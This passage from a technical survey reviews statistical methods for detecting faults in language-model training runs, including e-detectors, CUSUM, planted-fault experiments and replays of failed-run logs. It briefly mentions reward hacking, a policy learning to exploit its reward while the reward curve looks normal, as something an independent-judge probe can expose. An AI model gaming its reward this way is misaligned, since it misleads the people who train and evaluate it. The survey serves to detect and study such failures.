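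A fixed probe requires less compute. The trainer sets aside some prompts, never trains on them, and has the policy answer them every few steps. Changes in the training prompts then can't affect the score directly. The score still changes as the policy learns, but a better policy should score higher on the same questions, so the detector can ignore rises and look only for falls. If an independent judge scores the answers instead of the training reward, the probe can also reveal reward hacking that leaves the reward curve looking normal.

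The probe has to represent the intended task, and it adds noise and delay. With 200 independent questions and a success rate of 0.8, the score has a standard deviation of 0.028 if the trainer draws new questions each time. Reusing the same questions reduces the noise in comparisons between steps. If the trainer runs the probe every ten steps, up to nine steps can pass before a fault can affect the score.

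### E-detectors

A rule such as "the success rate on the probe should not fall below 80%" describes healthy behaviour without specifying how the score will move above that level. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to turn such a rule into a detector with a guaranteed average run length, even if the healthy values drift and depend on one another.

Their construction has an interpretation in terms of gambling. A gambler receives one dollar at every step and stakes everything against the claim that the run is healthy. The odds give the gambler no advantage in any run that fits the description, so after n steps the expected wealth is at most n dollars. The update is

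M_n = L_n (M_{n−1} + 1)

where M is the gambler's wealth and L is the factor by which the latest value multiplies it. L can't be negative, and in a healthy run its average, given everything that came before, can't exceed 1. The detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α.

The gambler has at least 1/α dollars when the alarm sounds. In a healthy run, the gambler's expected wealth at that time is at most the expected number of steps, so a false alarm takes at least 1/α steps on average. The same reasoning limits the chance of a false alarm within T steps to αT. Setting 1/α to 10,000 therefore keeps that chance to at most 5% in a 500-step run.

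For the probe, the gambler could place bets that multiply the wealth by 1.5 after each wrong answer and by 0.875 after each right one. At a success rate of 80%, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, and at any higher rate it is below 1. The guarantee therefore holds even if the success rate varies between 80% and 100%, provided the trainer draws the questions at random. If the rate falls to 70%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.028 per answer on average, and the wealth takes about 330 answers to reach 10,000.

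The detector can't find a fault that stays within the healthy description. If the policy has reached 95% and a fault takes it down to 82%, the gambler keeps losing. The declining entropy curve has the same problem, because a description that covers the whole healthy run has to allow any level above 0.50 nats. The fault at step 300 lowers entropy from 0.54 to 0.52, and the curve takes another 100 steps to decline to 0.50 and leave the healthy range. An engineer could make the limit fall as the step number rises, but that requires a forecast of the healthy curve, and the guarantee fails if the forecast is wrong.

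Shin and colleagues tested the e-detector on simulated coin tosses whose success rate rose from 0.5 to 0.6, with a target average run length of 500. A CUSUM that knew the new rate had a worst average delay of 91 tosses, and a generalized likelihood ratio detector had one of 124. Both used thresholds found by simulation. The e-detector used the general threshold of 1/α and performed well overall, with a shorter delay than CUSUM for some late changes. But the tosses were independent and had a constant rate before the change, so the experiment shows how the guarantee affects detection delay and doesn't test whether it tolerates drift.

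Their real example does have a drifting baseline. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, for a rise in the chance of winning from at most 49% to at least 51%. The detector raised no alarm during four weak seasons, in which the monthly win rate varied, then raised one during 2014–15, after the star player LeBron James returned. The detection is plausible, but one team's record can't establish a false-alarm rate.

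An e-detector can also monitor forecast residuals, but its guarantee then depends on the forecast being right about healthy behaviour. In an example from the manual for the *stcpR6* software package (Shin, 2024), the change comes at step 100 and the alarm at step 138, when a plot of the residuals still shows no obvious trend.

*Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2024) describes a method that doesn't need a healthy limit in advance. At each step, the method starts a new confidence sequence, a range that should contain the true value of some quantity at all later times. It raises an alarm when the ranges no longer have any value in common. The method also guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α and allows dependent data. But it is designed to detect any change in the quantity, so a healthy trend would eventually raise an alarm too.

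None of these guarantees ensures fast detection. A CUSUM version of the e-detector whose factor L is always 1 satisfies the false-alarm condition but never raises an alarm. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) proves that validity alone doesn't guarantee any particular detection speed, whereas the delay of a likelihood ratio follows the same approximate formula as CUSUM's. To choose good bets, an engineer still has to guess what a fault will look like.

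Shin and colleagues describe a version that compares two streams and requires only that their distributions match before the change, so the streams may drift as long as they drift together. This fits a monitored run and its control better than a fixed limit does, but an alarm would show only that the runs differ. The engineer would still have to find out which one is faulty.

### Two detectors for models that keep learning

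*Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) introduced NSD-RL, a method for detecting changes in a task or its reward function that affect performance. Average reward can also drop because the policy has changed, so NSD-RL estimates the reward of one fixed policy from two batches of data, collected ten iterations apart by different versions of the learner. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the fixed policy would have chosen more often than the learner did. If the task hasn't changed, the two estimates are equal on average.

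A statistical test compares the estimates. A CUSUM total rises by 1 if they differ at the 5% level and falls by 1 if they don't, and the alarm comes when the total reaches 3. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, the first false alarm would come after about 8,000 tests on average.

In tests on two small simulated control problems, balancing a pendulum and driving a car out of a valley, NSD-RL detected every gradually growing error introduced into a speed reading, with no false alarms. The average delay was 3.7 to 4.8 iterations, with 50 runs in each configuration.

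These conditions were favourable. NSD-RL started only after the policy had converged, and the researchers then cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.00001 to keep successive policies similar. Each run had only 50 monitored iterations before the change, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence about longer runs. The detector stores data for ten iterations and tests during the next ten. It also helped that the change always began at the start of a testing period, when all the stored data came from before the change. If an abrupt change had come at the start of a storing period, both sides of every comparison would have contained changed data, and the detector would have missed it.

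Importance sampling would be difficult with a language model, because the weights multiply across tokens. The bound on the estimate's variance contains a factor that equals 1 when the policies are identical. A factor of 1.01 per token would grow to about 21,000 over a 1,000-token answer. NSD-RL also wouldn't detect reward hacking. The reward function stays the same while the policy being trained learns to exploit it, so the fixed policy's reward wouldn't change.

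Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen (2020), in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints*, save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and use it to score the batches that arrive over the next 100 steps. The live network keeps learning while the checkpoint stays fixed. If the data keep the same distribution, the checkpoint's scores have no trend and are independent of each other. A generalized likelihood ratio test looks for a change in their mean or variance, and newer checkpoints regularly replace the old ones. Each successive test is allowed a smaller chance of error, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm between two real changes below a chosen limit, provided that the scores are normally distributed.

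The experiments used supervised learning on images, with tasks that changed at random times. A detection was correct if it fell within five steps of the true change, and each method's rating was the number of correct detections divided by the number of distinct true and detected changes. On the hardest benchmark, each new task replaced one of five image classes. With 20 images per batch, the checkpoint method reached 0.80 and the best setting of a Bayesian online detector reached 0.43. With 100 images per batch, most of this advantage disappeared, and the ratings were 0.98 and 0.96. The Bayesian detector used scores from the live network, which shift as it learns, so the comparison supports the use of a checkpoint more than the choice of test.

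The scores measure how accurately each method located the changes, but not how soon it raised an alarm. With the paper's settings, the checkpoint method tests every 50 steps and needs at least 25 values after a change, so an alarm typically comes 25 to 75 steps after the change. The first test is at step 100, which is too late to catch an early collapse.

Reinforcement learning also undermines the assumption that learning doesn't change the data, because the policy generates the answers it trains on. A checkpoint's scores on those answers would drift as the policy moved away from it, much as policy KL does. The method would work better if the checkpoint generated its own answers to the new training prompts. Its reward would then change only if the prompts or the scoring changed, which would help an engineer tell a harder batch of problems from a deteriorating policy. To detect the deterioration,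 the engineer would still need to run a fixed probe on the live policy.

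## Experiments with a known change point

Measuring a detection delay requires knowing when the change happened. In an ordinary failed run, researchers have to date the failure afterwards, and YSS and colleagues give two dates, about 100 steps apart, for the same collapse. An experimenter can avoid this problem by training normally and then switching to a harmful setting at a chosen step.

The training recipe has to switch partway through the run. Suppose one run uses a normal learning rate from step 0 and another uses a rate 15 times higher from step 0. A detector calibrated on the first run may well raise an alarm on the second, but this shows only that the two recipes produce different curves. Neither run contains a change point, because neither recipe changes at any step. A detector that takes its baseline from a run's own early steps would do even worse, because it would treat the faulty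 run's level as normal.

### Forks from a healthy run

Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, deliberately introduced faults into the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-0.6B. With each of three random seeds, Wang trained the model normally for 300 steps, saved a checkpoint, and continued from it in four branches of 600 steps. One branch stayed healthy, and the others switched to a much higher learning rate, duplicated training data, or data from a different domain. The change point is therefore known to be step 300, and the healthy branch shows what would have happened without a fault.

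Every ten steps, Wang measured five statistics of the model's internal activations, along with the loss on a fixed set of held-out text. The best known of the five statistics, RankMe, estimates how many directions the activations spread over, and engineers often treat a drop in it as a sign of damage. The monitor ran a two-sided CUSUM with a slack of 0.5 on each statistic and raised an alarm when any of the ten totals, two per statistic, crossed its threshold.

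Wang set the baselines and thresholds on the healthy branches of two seeds and tested the monitor on all four branches of the third, using each seed once as the test. The separation matters because anyone can choose a threshold that gives no false alarms on a given set of healthy runs. Reporting no false alarms on those same runs is, in Wang's words, "a definition, not a result". Wang also fixed the protocol before looking at any damaged branch.

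The table gives the results in steps after the fork. A loss breach is the first measurement more than three standard deviations above the healthy mean.

| Fault | First alarm | Loss breach | Lead time for each seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High learning rate | 10–20 | 10 | 0, −10, −10 |
| Duplicated data | 20–30 | 20–30 | +10, −10, 0 |
| New domain | 20–60 | 10 | −10, −20, −50 |

The monitor detected all nine faults within 60 steps, or six measurements. Its alarm came before the loss breach in one case, by one measurement, and at the same time in two. In the other six cases, the loss breach came first.

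The held-out loss was hard to beat because it had almost no noise. Wang measured it on the same 31,000 tokens each time, and its standard deviation in healthy training was about 0.01 nats, so a rise of 0.03 nats was enough to breach the threshold. A team that already has such a measurement would do better to monitor it directly.

The internal statistics were more useful for identifying the fault. Duplicated data raised mean-centred RankMe by 65 to 74, from about 814, and raised the held-out loss from about 2.6 to between 3.9 and 4.6. A high learning rate lowered mean-centred RankMe by 5 to 16. A monitor set to detect only falls in RankMe never raised an alarm on the duplicated data, the most damaging of the three faults, which is good evidence for monitoring both rises and falls.

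On the new-domain branch, loss on held-out mathematics problems fell from 1.40 to 1.10, while loss on the original kind of text rose from 2.58 to 2.98. Whether an alarm on that branch is correct depends on how much the team cares about performance on the original text.

### False alarms on healthy runs the monitor hasn't seen

The monitor also raised false alarms on all three held-out healthy branches, at 60, 460 and 450 steps after the fork. The slowest correct alarm took at least as long as the 60-step false alarm.

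Low thresholds didn't cause the false alarms. The thresholds ranged from 12 to 20 standard deviations. With independent noise, a two-sided CUSUM with a threshold of 12 has an average run length of about half a million measurements, and each healthy branch had only about 60 measurements.

Part of the problem was that healthy seeds settled at slightly different levels. Mean-centred RankMe was 814.2 for one seed but 812.9 and 813.1 for the other two, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 within each seed. The first seed was therefore 2.4 standard deviations above the baseline of 813.0. After subtracting the slack, each measurement added about 1.9 to the CUSUM total. At that rate the total would reach a threshold of 12 after six or seven measurements, and the false alarm on this seed came at the sixth.

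After seeing the first results, Wang ran a second analysis that subtracted each branch's value at the fork to remove these offsets. This eliminated the false alarm on the first seed, but the other two healthy branches raised alarms earlier than before, at 140 and 240 steps. This may be because any noise in the measurement at the fork becomes a permanent offset for the rest of the branch. The monitor still detected every fault within 60 steps, but it no longer led the loss in any of the nine cases.

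The counts for the detection delay (at most 60 steps) and the first false alarm (after at least 140 steps) both start at the fork, so the margin between them may not hold in a real run, where the monitor would be active long before any fault. If the fault came after 300 healthy steps, a detector like this one could easily have raised a false alarm already.

### The union bound and the number of healthy runs

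Watching five statistics in two directions means running ten tests at once, any of which can raise a false alarm. The **union bound** limits the total risk. It states that the chance of at least one false alarm is no greater than the sum of the separate chances:

P(any false alarm within H steps) ≤ P₁ + P₂ + … + P₁₀

If each of the ten tests has at most a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the total chance is at most 5%. At least 95% of healthy runs then reach step H without an alarm, so the monitor's average run length is at least 0.95H. For a branch of 600 steps, that is at least 570 steps.

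The bound holds however strongly the channels depend on each other, but it makes the tests somewhat more cautious than necessary. If all ten tests always raised their false alarms together, the total chance of a false alarm would be 0.5% rather than 5%.

The guarantee also requires evidence that each test meets its 0.5% false-alarm limit, and two healthy runs are too few to provide it. Even if neither run triggers an alarm, a test's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 healthy runs without an alarm.

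Calibrating the monitor as a whole, by counting a healthy run as a false alarm if any channel raises one, takes fewer runs than calibrating each channel separately. About 59 healthy runs without an alarm would show with 95% confidence that the total false-alarm rate is below 5%. Most teams could not train a large model nearly that many times, but they could reuse the logs of earlier runs if the training recipe stayed the same.

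Two calibration runs are too few to set reliable thresholds. If each test's threshold is the highest total it reached on either run, a third healthy run of the same kind has a one-in-three chance of exceeding it. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. Wang simulated 12 independent channels with two calibration runs and found a false-alarm rate of 98.5%. The three false alarms in the real experiment are therefore about what the design should have produced, even without the offsets between seeds.

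### Planted faults in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

*Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the planted-fault experiment closest to the runs that engineers want to monitor. Zhang, Jia and colleagues injected 16 types of fault into the reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of a language model on arithmetic-style problems. Their benchmark contains 768 faulty runs but again only 11 healthy ones. The logged channels include reward, policy KL, entropy and answer length. The runs are short, typically 20 steps for the obvious faults and up to 40 for the subtle ones.

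Their detector compares a run with a profile of healthy training and gives the run a single severity score. It achieved an F-score of 88% on the obvious faults and 74% on the subtle ones. There were so few healthy runs that these F-scores barely measure false alarms. If the first F-score was computed on all 320 runs with obvious faults and all 11 healthy runs, a rule that flagged every run would have scored 98%.

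Zhang and colleagues also made detection easier by keeping only the runs in which a program found the expected signature of the fault in the log. Some injected faults began partway through training, so the benchmark could in principle be used to measure delay. But precision, recall and the F-score are calculated from results for whole runs, so a detector can score well on all three even if it raises its alarm too late to help.

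A fault that made policy KL explode also showed clearly in answer length. But faults in how the trainer assigns credit for a reward left reward, policy KL, entropy and answer length close to their curves in healthy runs.

### When a short delay means nothing

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured detection delay on reward curves in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using small networks rather than a language model. One agent told another which coloured landmark to move towards, and both learned from a shared reward. The researchers changed which landmark earned the reward after 20,000 of the 40,000 episodes.

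They monitored the reward with a rolling Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compared the newest ten values with earlier ones from a 25-value window. They tried it on the raw reward, on an eight-episode moving average, and on a measure of how much that average varied. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Input to the test | False alarms before the change | Delay (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0 | 18,424 in one run, missed in two |
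| Moving average | 298 | 104 |
| Variability of the moving average | 11 | 251 |

The moving average had the shortest measured mean delay, 104 episodes, but this is no evidence that the test responded to the change. The test raised 298 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. A detector that raised alarms at random at that rate would have a shorter mean delay, about 67 episodes.

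The variability measure did better than chance. It raised a false alarm about once every 1,900 episodes, so a random alarm would have come within 251 episodes of the change only about one time in eight. In a second experiment, the researchers changed the colours of the landmarks, and the measure's mean delay was 262 episodes, with eight earlier false alarms. This result may not carry over to new runs, because they chose the measure's settings partly on the same seeds and the delay was sensitive to the length of the moving average. Lengthening the average from eight episodes to ten increased the delay to 1,100 episodes, and shortening it to five increased the delay to 674.

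The threshold explains why the other two inputs behaved so differently. It required the largest gap between the two distributions to exceed 0.92, so nearly all the newest values had to lie on one side of the earlier ones. Noisy raw rewards almost never separate that cleanly, but smoothed rewards often do because neighbouring averages are strongly correlated.

### A decline in which most signals improved

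Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, studied a failure that the training loss didn't show. Kakati used self-supervised learning to train small image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Each encoder received two versions of each picture, without labels, and learned to give them similar features.

A simulator generated each picture from three known factors, two for shape and one for energy, so Kakati could test at every checkpoint how accurately a linear formula recovered the factors from the encoder's features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy rose, fell sharply and never returned to its peak. The training loss kept falling throughout. Of eleven signals that need no labels, eight had better values in the runs where accuracy declined than in the runs where it did not.

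Kakati could date these declines from the known factors, although Kakati hadn't introduced them deliberately. The onset is the first checkpoint after the peak at which accuracy has fallen by a fifth of its eventual drop. The rule is retrospective, and Kakati chose it after inspecting most of the runs.

The alarm test used CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on 26 declining runs and 13 others. An alarm was timely if it came within ten epochs (5,000 training steps, or one checkpoint interval) before or after the onset. The table shows the best results for three signals, along with one special case.

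| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declining runs | False alarms in 13 other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, a term in the training loss | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, the decay of the feature spectrum | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |
| LiDAR with redrawn shapes | 23–25 | 0 or 1 |

RankMe gave six timely alarms and the training loss gave four. Even the best result, nine timely alarms, is unimpressive, because a detector that raised its first alarm at a random checkpoint in every run would get about three to six. Kakati also picked out that result only after seeing the results of more than 150 combinations of signal, detector and calibration method.

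LiDAR measures how evenly the differences between groups of pictures spread across the encoder's features. In its standard form, it produced at most three timely alarms. Kakati had first computed it by mistake on groups in which every picture had the same energy but a different shape. These groups differed mainly in energy, so the score changed when the encoder's record of energy deteriorated. Using this version of the score on the same runs, the same CUSUM and EWMA detectors caught nearly every decline with hardly any false alarms.

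This version is impractical as a monitor because it requires knowing which factors matter and being able to redraw one while holding another fixed. But it shows that the detectors worked. They failed on the other signals because those signals contained too little information about the decline.

### Comparing each run with its controls

Kakati also tested whether control runs improve the alarms. The first calibration method compared each run with its own values from epochs 30 to 60. Seven of the 26 declines began in that period, so their baselines already contained the fault. The second method took each signal's change since the previous checkpoint, subtracted the median change in four control runs at the same epoch, and divided the result by the controls' usual variability.

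The effect of the control reference depended on the signal. For κ, a measure of how unevenly the features spread, it greatly reduced false alarms and left the number of timely alarms about the same. For TwoNN with Page–Hinkley, it added timely alarms but also triggered alarms on most of the non-declining runs of one encoder design. SIGReg produced its nine timely alarms without the control reference.

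The control runs trained on pictures with a different distribution of shapes, chosen because such runs didn't decline, so a difference from the controls could reflect the data rather than a fault. Each encoder design also had only four controls. A fifth healthy run has a one-in-five chance of exceeding the highest value in four others, so a threshold at that value would produce two or three false alarms in 13 runs. Kakati set the threshold 10% higher, which helps somewhat. The experiment gives reason to be cautious about using controls from another recipe, but it doesn't show how well closely matched controls would work.

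### Why lead times range from none to thousands of steps

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability*, report far longer lead times, this time in pretraining. They injected a numerical fault into flash attention, a fast way to compute attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. While calculating weight updates, their code set the lowest bits of some 16-bit numbers to zero, which biased the rounding errors in one direction.

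Over n samples, the accumulated error from a constant bias grows in proportion to n, while the error from random noise grows only in proportion to √n. The bias also points in similar directions each time, so the weight changes gradually concentrate in a few directions. The researchers measured this concentration by comparing snapshots of the weights that control attention.

In the faulty run, the loss diverged at about step 22,000. The change in the product of two attention weight matrices began to look abnormal at about step 5,000, roughly 17,000 steps before the divergence, and the change in the separate matrices at about step 13,000, roughly 9,000 steps before it.

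For these figures, Huang and colleagues judged a signal abnormal when its curve departed from that of a baseline run. They set no alarm threshold and counted no false alarms. The reported steps are therefore approximate, and the paper also places the later signal anywhere from step 10,000 to step 14,000. They don't report when the fault began, so the detection delay is unknown. If the fault was present from the start, the earliest signal took 5,000 steps to appear.

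Changes in learning rate and batch size left the attention signal within its healthy range, which suggests that the signal doesn't respond to every change in the recipe. But it is still unknown how much the signal varies between healthy runs with different seeds, and offsets between such runs caused one of Wang's false alarms.

Wang's and Huang's results differ partly because the faults were different. A much higher learning rate or duplicated data immediately changes what a model learns, so the held-out loss rose within one to three measurements of the fork and left almost no time for an earlier warning. A small rounding bias can build up in parts of the weights that have little effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss changes only when training starts to rely on those parts. In that case, an internal measurement could detect the fault before the loss changes.

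An alarm's measured lead or lag also depends heavily on the reference event. Wang used a second, looser limit on the new-domain branches, a held-out loss 0.30 nats above the healthy branch's. The three branches crossed it 190 to 220 steps after the fork. Measured against this crossing, the alarms that had lagged by 10 to 50 steps would have led by 160 to 200. The breach of the tight loss limit at step 10 would have led by 180 to 210 steps, so the loss would still have been the better monitor.

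Huang and colleagues measured their lead against the divergence of the training loss, which is a late event. They don't report when a sensitive test would first have found the faulty run's loss above the baseline's. The lead over such a test might be shorter than 17,000 steps, but some of it would probably remain if the loss really was unaffected for most of that time.

Wang's monitor had to cross thresholds set on other healthy runs, while Huang's signals only had to differ from a baseline. The long lead in pretraining is a promising observation about one fault, but it has not yet been measured for a detector.

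In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the held-out reference is often a success rate, which is much noisier than the loss Wang used. On the 200-question probe described earlier, the success rate must fall by more than eight percentage points to breach three standard deviations. Entropy or policy KL might therefore have more time to give an early warning than Wang's internal statistics had. Testing this would require forking healthy reinforcement-learning runs at a known step and keeping enough healthy branches to measure the false-alarm rate.

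## Alarms tested on the logs of real runs

Forking enough healthy runs to calibrate a monitor takes a lot of compute, but many teams already have logs of successful and failed runs. They can replay a log by feeding it to a detector one value at a time, as if the run were still going. Replays of successful runs show how often the detector would have raised a false alarm. Replays of failed runs show whether an alarm would have come before the failure and how much compute stopping the run then would have saved.

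A log doesn't record when a fault began, so a replay measures lead time rather than detection delay. A replay also usually can't show what would have happened if an engineer had acted on the alarm. The run might have recovered by itself, or it might have failed again after a restart.

### One hundred failed runs

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested monitors on public logs from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They found 358 runs with one of four failures: an explosion of policy KL, a collapse in reward, a jump in loss that never recovered, or a value that became NaN or infinite. They drew 100 of these and matched each with two healthy runs from the same source.

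All 100 failures came after at least 14% of the planned training. In a 500-step run, that is step 70, so the test provides little evidence about collapses between steps 20 and 50.

Each monitor scored a run at up to four points between 10% and 90% of the planned training, using everything logged by then, and could raise one alarm per run. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on runs from other sources, allowing one false alarm per five healthy runs. The last two columns of the table are percentages of a run's planned training, averaged over all failed or all healthy runs.

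| Monitor | Failures caught | Training saved per failed run | Training lost per healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-spike rule | 17% | 4% | 12% |
| Gradient-norm rule | 30% | 11% | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 35% | 9% | 8% |
| Boosted trees | 41% | 20% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 7% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 7% | 15% |

The gradient norm is the overall size of the gradient at a step. Boosted trees combine many small decision trees, and here they took summary statistics of the curves as input. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, general-purpose language models from Anthropic and OpenAI, read the log along with the run's settings, description and code.

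Flagging one run in five at random would catch about one failure in five, so the loss-spike rule did no better than chance. The boosted trees did better than chance (95% interval 32% to 51%) but still missed most failures.

The trees also seem to have flagged risky runs long before anything went wrong, rather than detecting a change. Their median lead time was 60% of the planned training. The logistic regression, which predicted failure within the next 10% of training, had a median lead time of 10%.

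None of these monitors was a CUSUM or a Bayesian change-point detector, and the test's checks were too far apart to suit either. The median reinforcement-learning run in the researchers' wider benchmark logged 518 points. In a 500-step run, four evenly spaced checks between 10% and 90% of the run are about 130 steps apart, so a collapse could begin and end between two of them. A detector that responds within ten steps would therefore score little better than a slower one.

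### What the alarms would have cost

Stopping every run at the boosted trees' first alarm would have saved the equivalent of 20 full runs across the 100 failures, but it would also have cut healthy training equivalent to 34 full runs. If healthy training lost and doomed training avoided count equally, stopping at every alarm is a net benefit only when more than 46% of runs fail. For the loss-spike rule, that figure is 75%.

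Failed runs make up a third of this sample because the researchers chose that ratio, so the test doesn't show how often runs fail in practice. If one run in ten failed, then among 100 runs the boosted trees would catch about four of the ten failures and raise about 18 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

An alarm can also prompt an engineer to read some of the model's answers instead of ending the run. If the engineer lets healthy runs continue, a false alarm takes only a few minutes of attention, and one per five healthy runs may be acceptable. That rate would be far too high for a monitor that stops runs automatically.

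The reasons given for an alarm could help an engineer decide whether to trust it. In a sample of 90 alarms with stated reasons, those reasons included the run's settings for 77% of the false alarms and 50% of the correct early ones. The reasons for the correct alarms more often included the shape of the curve or the gradient norm. An unusual learning rate may justify watching a run more closely, but it isn't evidence that the run has changed.

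### When the label and the alarm use the same curve

A simple threshold on policy KL caught 51% of the failures, more than any monitor in the table. Zhao and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because 38 of the 100 runs were labeled failures based on their policy KL. This is label leakage, in which a monitor uses the same measurement that defines the labels.

Suppose a run is labelled a failure when its policy KL exceeds 10. An alarm set at a KL of 5 will go off before the failure in every run where the KL climbs gradually, even if policy KL has nothing to do with the quality of the model. The alarm's high score then shows only that the KL passes 5 before it reaches 10.

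If the KL threshold caught all 38 failures defined by KL, then it caught only 13 of the other 62 (21%), about as many as expected by chance at this false-alarm rate. The alarm may still be useful to a team that wants to keep policy KL low for its own sake, but its score is not evidence that it predicts other failures.

Leaving out one monitor doesn't remove the problem entirely. The loss-spike rule uses the same curve that defines the loss-jump failures, and the language models had access to the other logged curves. A cleaner test would define failure by a measure that no monitor has access to, such as a score on held-out problems. Kakati did this for image encoders, but without a nominal limit on false alarms.

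### Reinforcement-learning failures and forecasts

The results above pool all three kinds of training. Another test by Zhao and colleagues separates failures by type, and two of the types, policy KL explosions and reward collapses, occur mainly in reinforcement learning. The monitor received a stretch of log that ended a fixed time before the failure. Its score is the probability that it rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

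For reward collapses, the boosted trees' score fell from 0.81 immediately before the failure to 0.53 at a lead of 30% of the planned training. For policy KL explosions, the score was only 0.58 at a lead of 10% (50 steps in a 500-step run) and no better than chance at 15%.

Recent values also gave the language models most of their information, with all kinds of training pooled. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored 0.73 and 0.74 when given the last 10% of the log, cut off at a 2% lead before the failure. They scored between 0.53 and 0.56 when given only the first 10% of the run or only its settings. This supports concentrating on recent values, as change detectors do, although a warning so close to the failure leaves little compute to save.

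*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* mainly tests forecasts rather than alarms. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run and predicts the rest. Its skill is one minus the ratio of its error to the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value, so a skill of 0 means it does no better than the baseline.

| Forecaster | Skill on loss curves (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning) | Skill on reinforcement-learning curves, mostly reward |
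|---|---|---|
| LC-PFN, the best curve fitter | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

A detector that monitors forecast residuals needs a good forecast of healthy behaviour. On reward curves, the best curve fitter had only 13% less error than a flat line, so extrapolating the early part of the curve would give a poor baseline. Small models trained on thousands of public runs did worse than the flat line on the reinforcement-learning test.

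Curves from earlier runs can help more than further analysis of the current one. When the researchers added the complete curves of three similar runs to the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39%. This supports using logs from comparable runs as a baseline, although the researchers didn't show the same gain on reward curves.

Two of the forecasting methods also served as monitors, rating a run as risky when they predicted that its curve would get worse. Their scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.48, no better than chance. Monitoring residuals might still work, because a collapse that the forecast missed can show up as a gap between the forecast and the real curve.

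### Warnings before loss spikes in a small transformer

Warnings have been much more successful on a narrower problem. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) used supervised training to teach small transformers to add numbers modulo 97. They deliberately chose a spike-prone setting, where the loss can fall very low and then suddenly shoot up.

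A spike began when the average log loss over the next ten updates corresponded to more than a tenfold rise above the median of the previous 200 updates, and the rise exceeded six times the usual spread. The first non-finite loss also counted as a spike.

The researchers used eight runs of each of four training recipes, four to choose the warning rules and four to test them. Each run lasted 8,000 updates. They used the first group of runs to set each threshold so that it gave no more than two false alarms per 10,000 updates, then kept it fixed. A warning counted as correct if it came in the 500 updates before a spike.

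| Statistic | Spikes caught, out of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss since the last check | 23 | 2.34 |
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 |
| Effective number of directions in the loss | 23 | 2.66 |
| MG, an estimate of the loss curve's dimension | 22 | 2.44 |
| Minimum gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 |
| Maximum attention logit | 4 | 1.70 |

Neither the effective number of directions nor MG, the statistic the paper proposes, did better than the minimum loss. The effective number of directions is how many independent patterns account for most of the variation among many short sequences of loss values. MG estimates how quickly the number of similar sequences grows as the definition of "similar" loosens.

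Roughness is the standard deviation of the changes between successive log losses, divided by the standard deviation of the log losses. The warning came when roughness was low, so the curve had become unusually smooth for its overall variation. A detector for shifts in the mean might miss this, because the correlation between neighbouring values can change while their average stays the same.

These results are far better than chance, since random warnings at a rate of 2.66 per 10,000 updates would catch only about three of the 23 spikes. But that rate also amounts to roughly 25 false alarms, about one for each spike. Every statistic that caught all 23 spikes exceeded the limit of two false alarms per 10,000 updates on the test runs. A detector that stays within the limit on one set of runs may exceed it on the next, even when the recipes are the same.

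The test runs used the same task and recipes as the runs for choosing the rules, so they show little about how well the rules would work on other models. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fitted an MG rule to detect interventions, such as freezing layers, in one image classifier, then applied it unchanged to other settings. There it detected 26 of 87 interventions and raised false alarms in 10 of 58 comparison runs.

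### Loss spikes in the pretraining of large models

Two reports from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describe spikes at a much larger scale. *K2-V2* (2025) covers the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model, and *K2-Horizon* covers six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The reports include spikes on discarded branches, which are stretches of training that the team abandoned by resuming from an earlier checkpoint.

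Both reports count a spike when the loss is more than five robust standard deviations above its median over a trailing window of 1% of the full training run. In *K2-Horizon*, an episode lasts until the loss has stayed less than two robust standard deviations above the median for three steps.

A window covering 1% of the run contains 11,000 values in a run of 1.1 million steps, but would contain only five in a 500-step reinforcement-learning run. Five values are far too few to estimate the spread reliably, so the 1% rule would have to be changed for runs that short.

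The table gives the counts from *K2-Horizon*. Rollbacks include only cases where the team rewound by more than 250 steps, the usual interval between checkpoints.

| Model | Steps | Spikes kept in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 |
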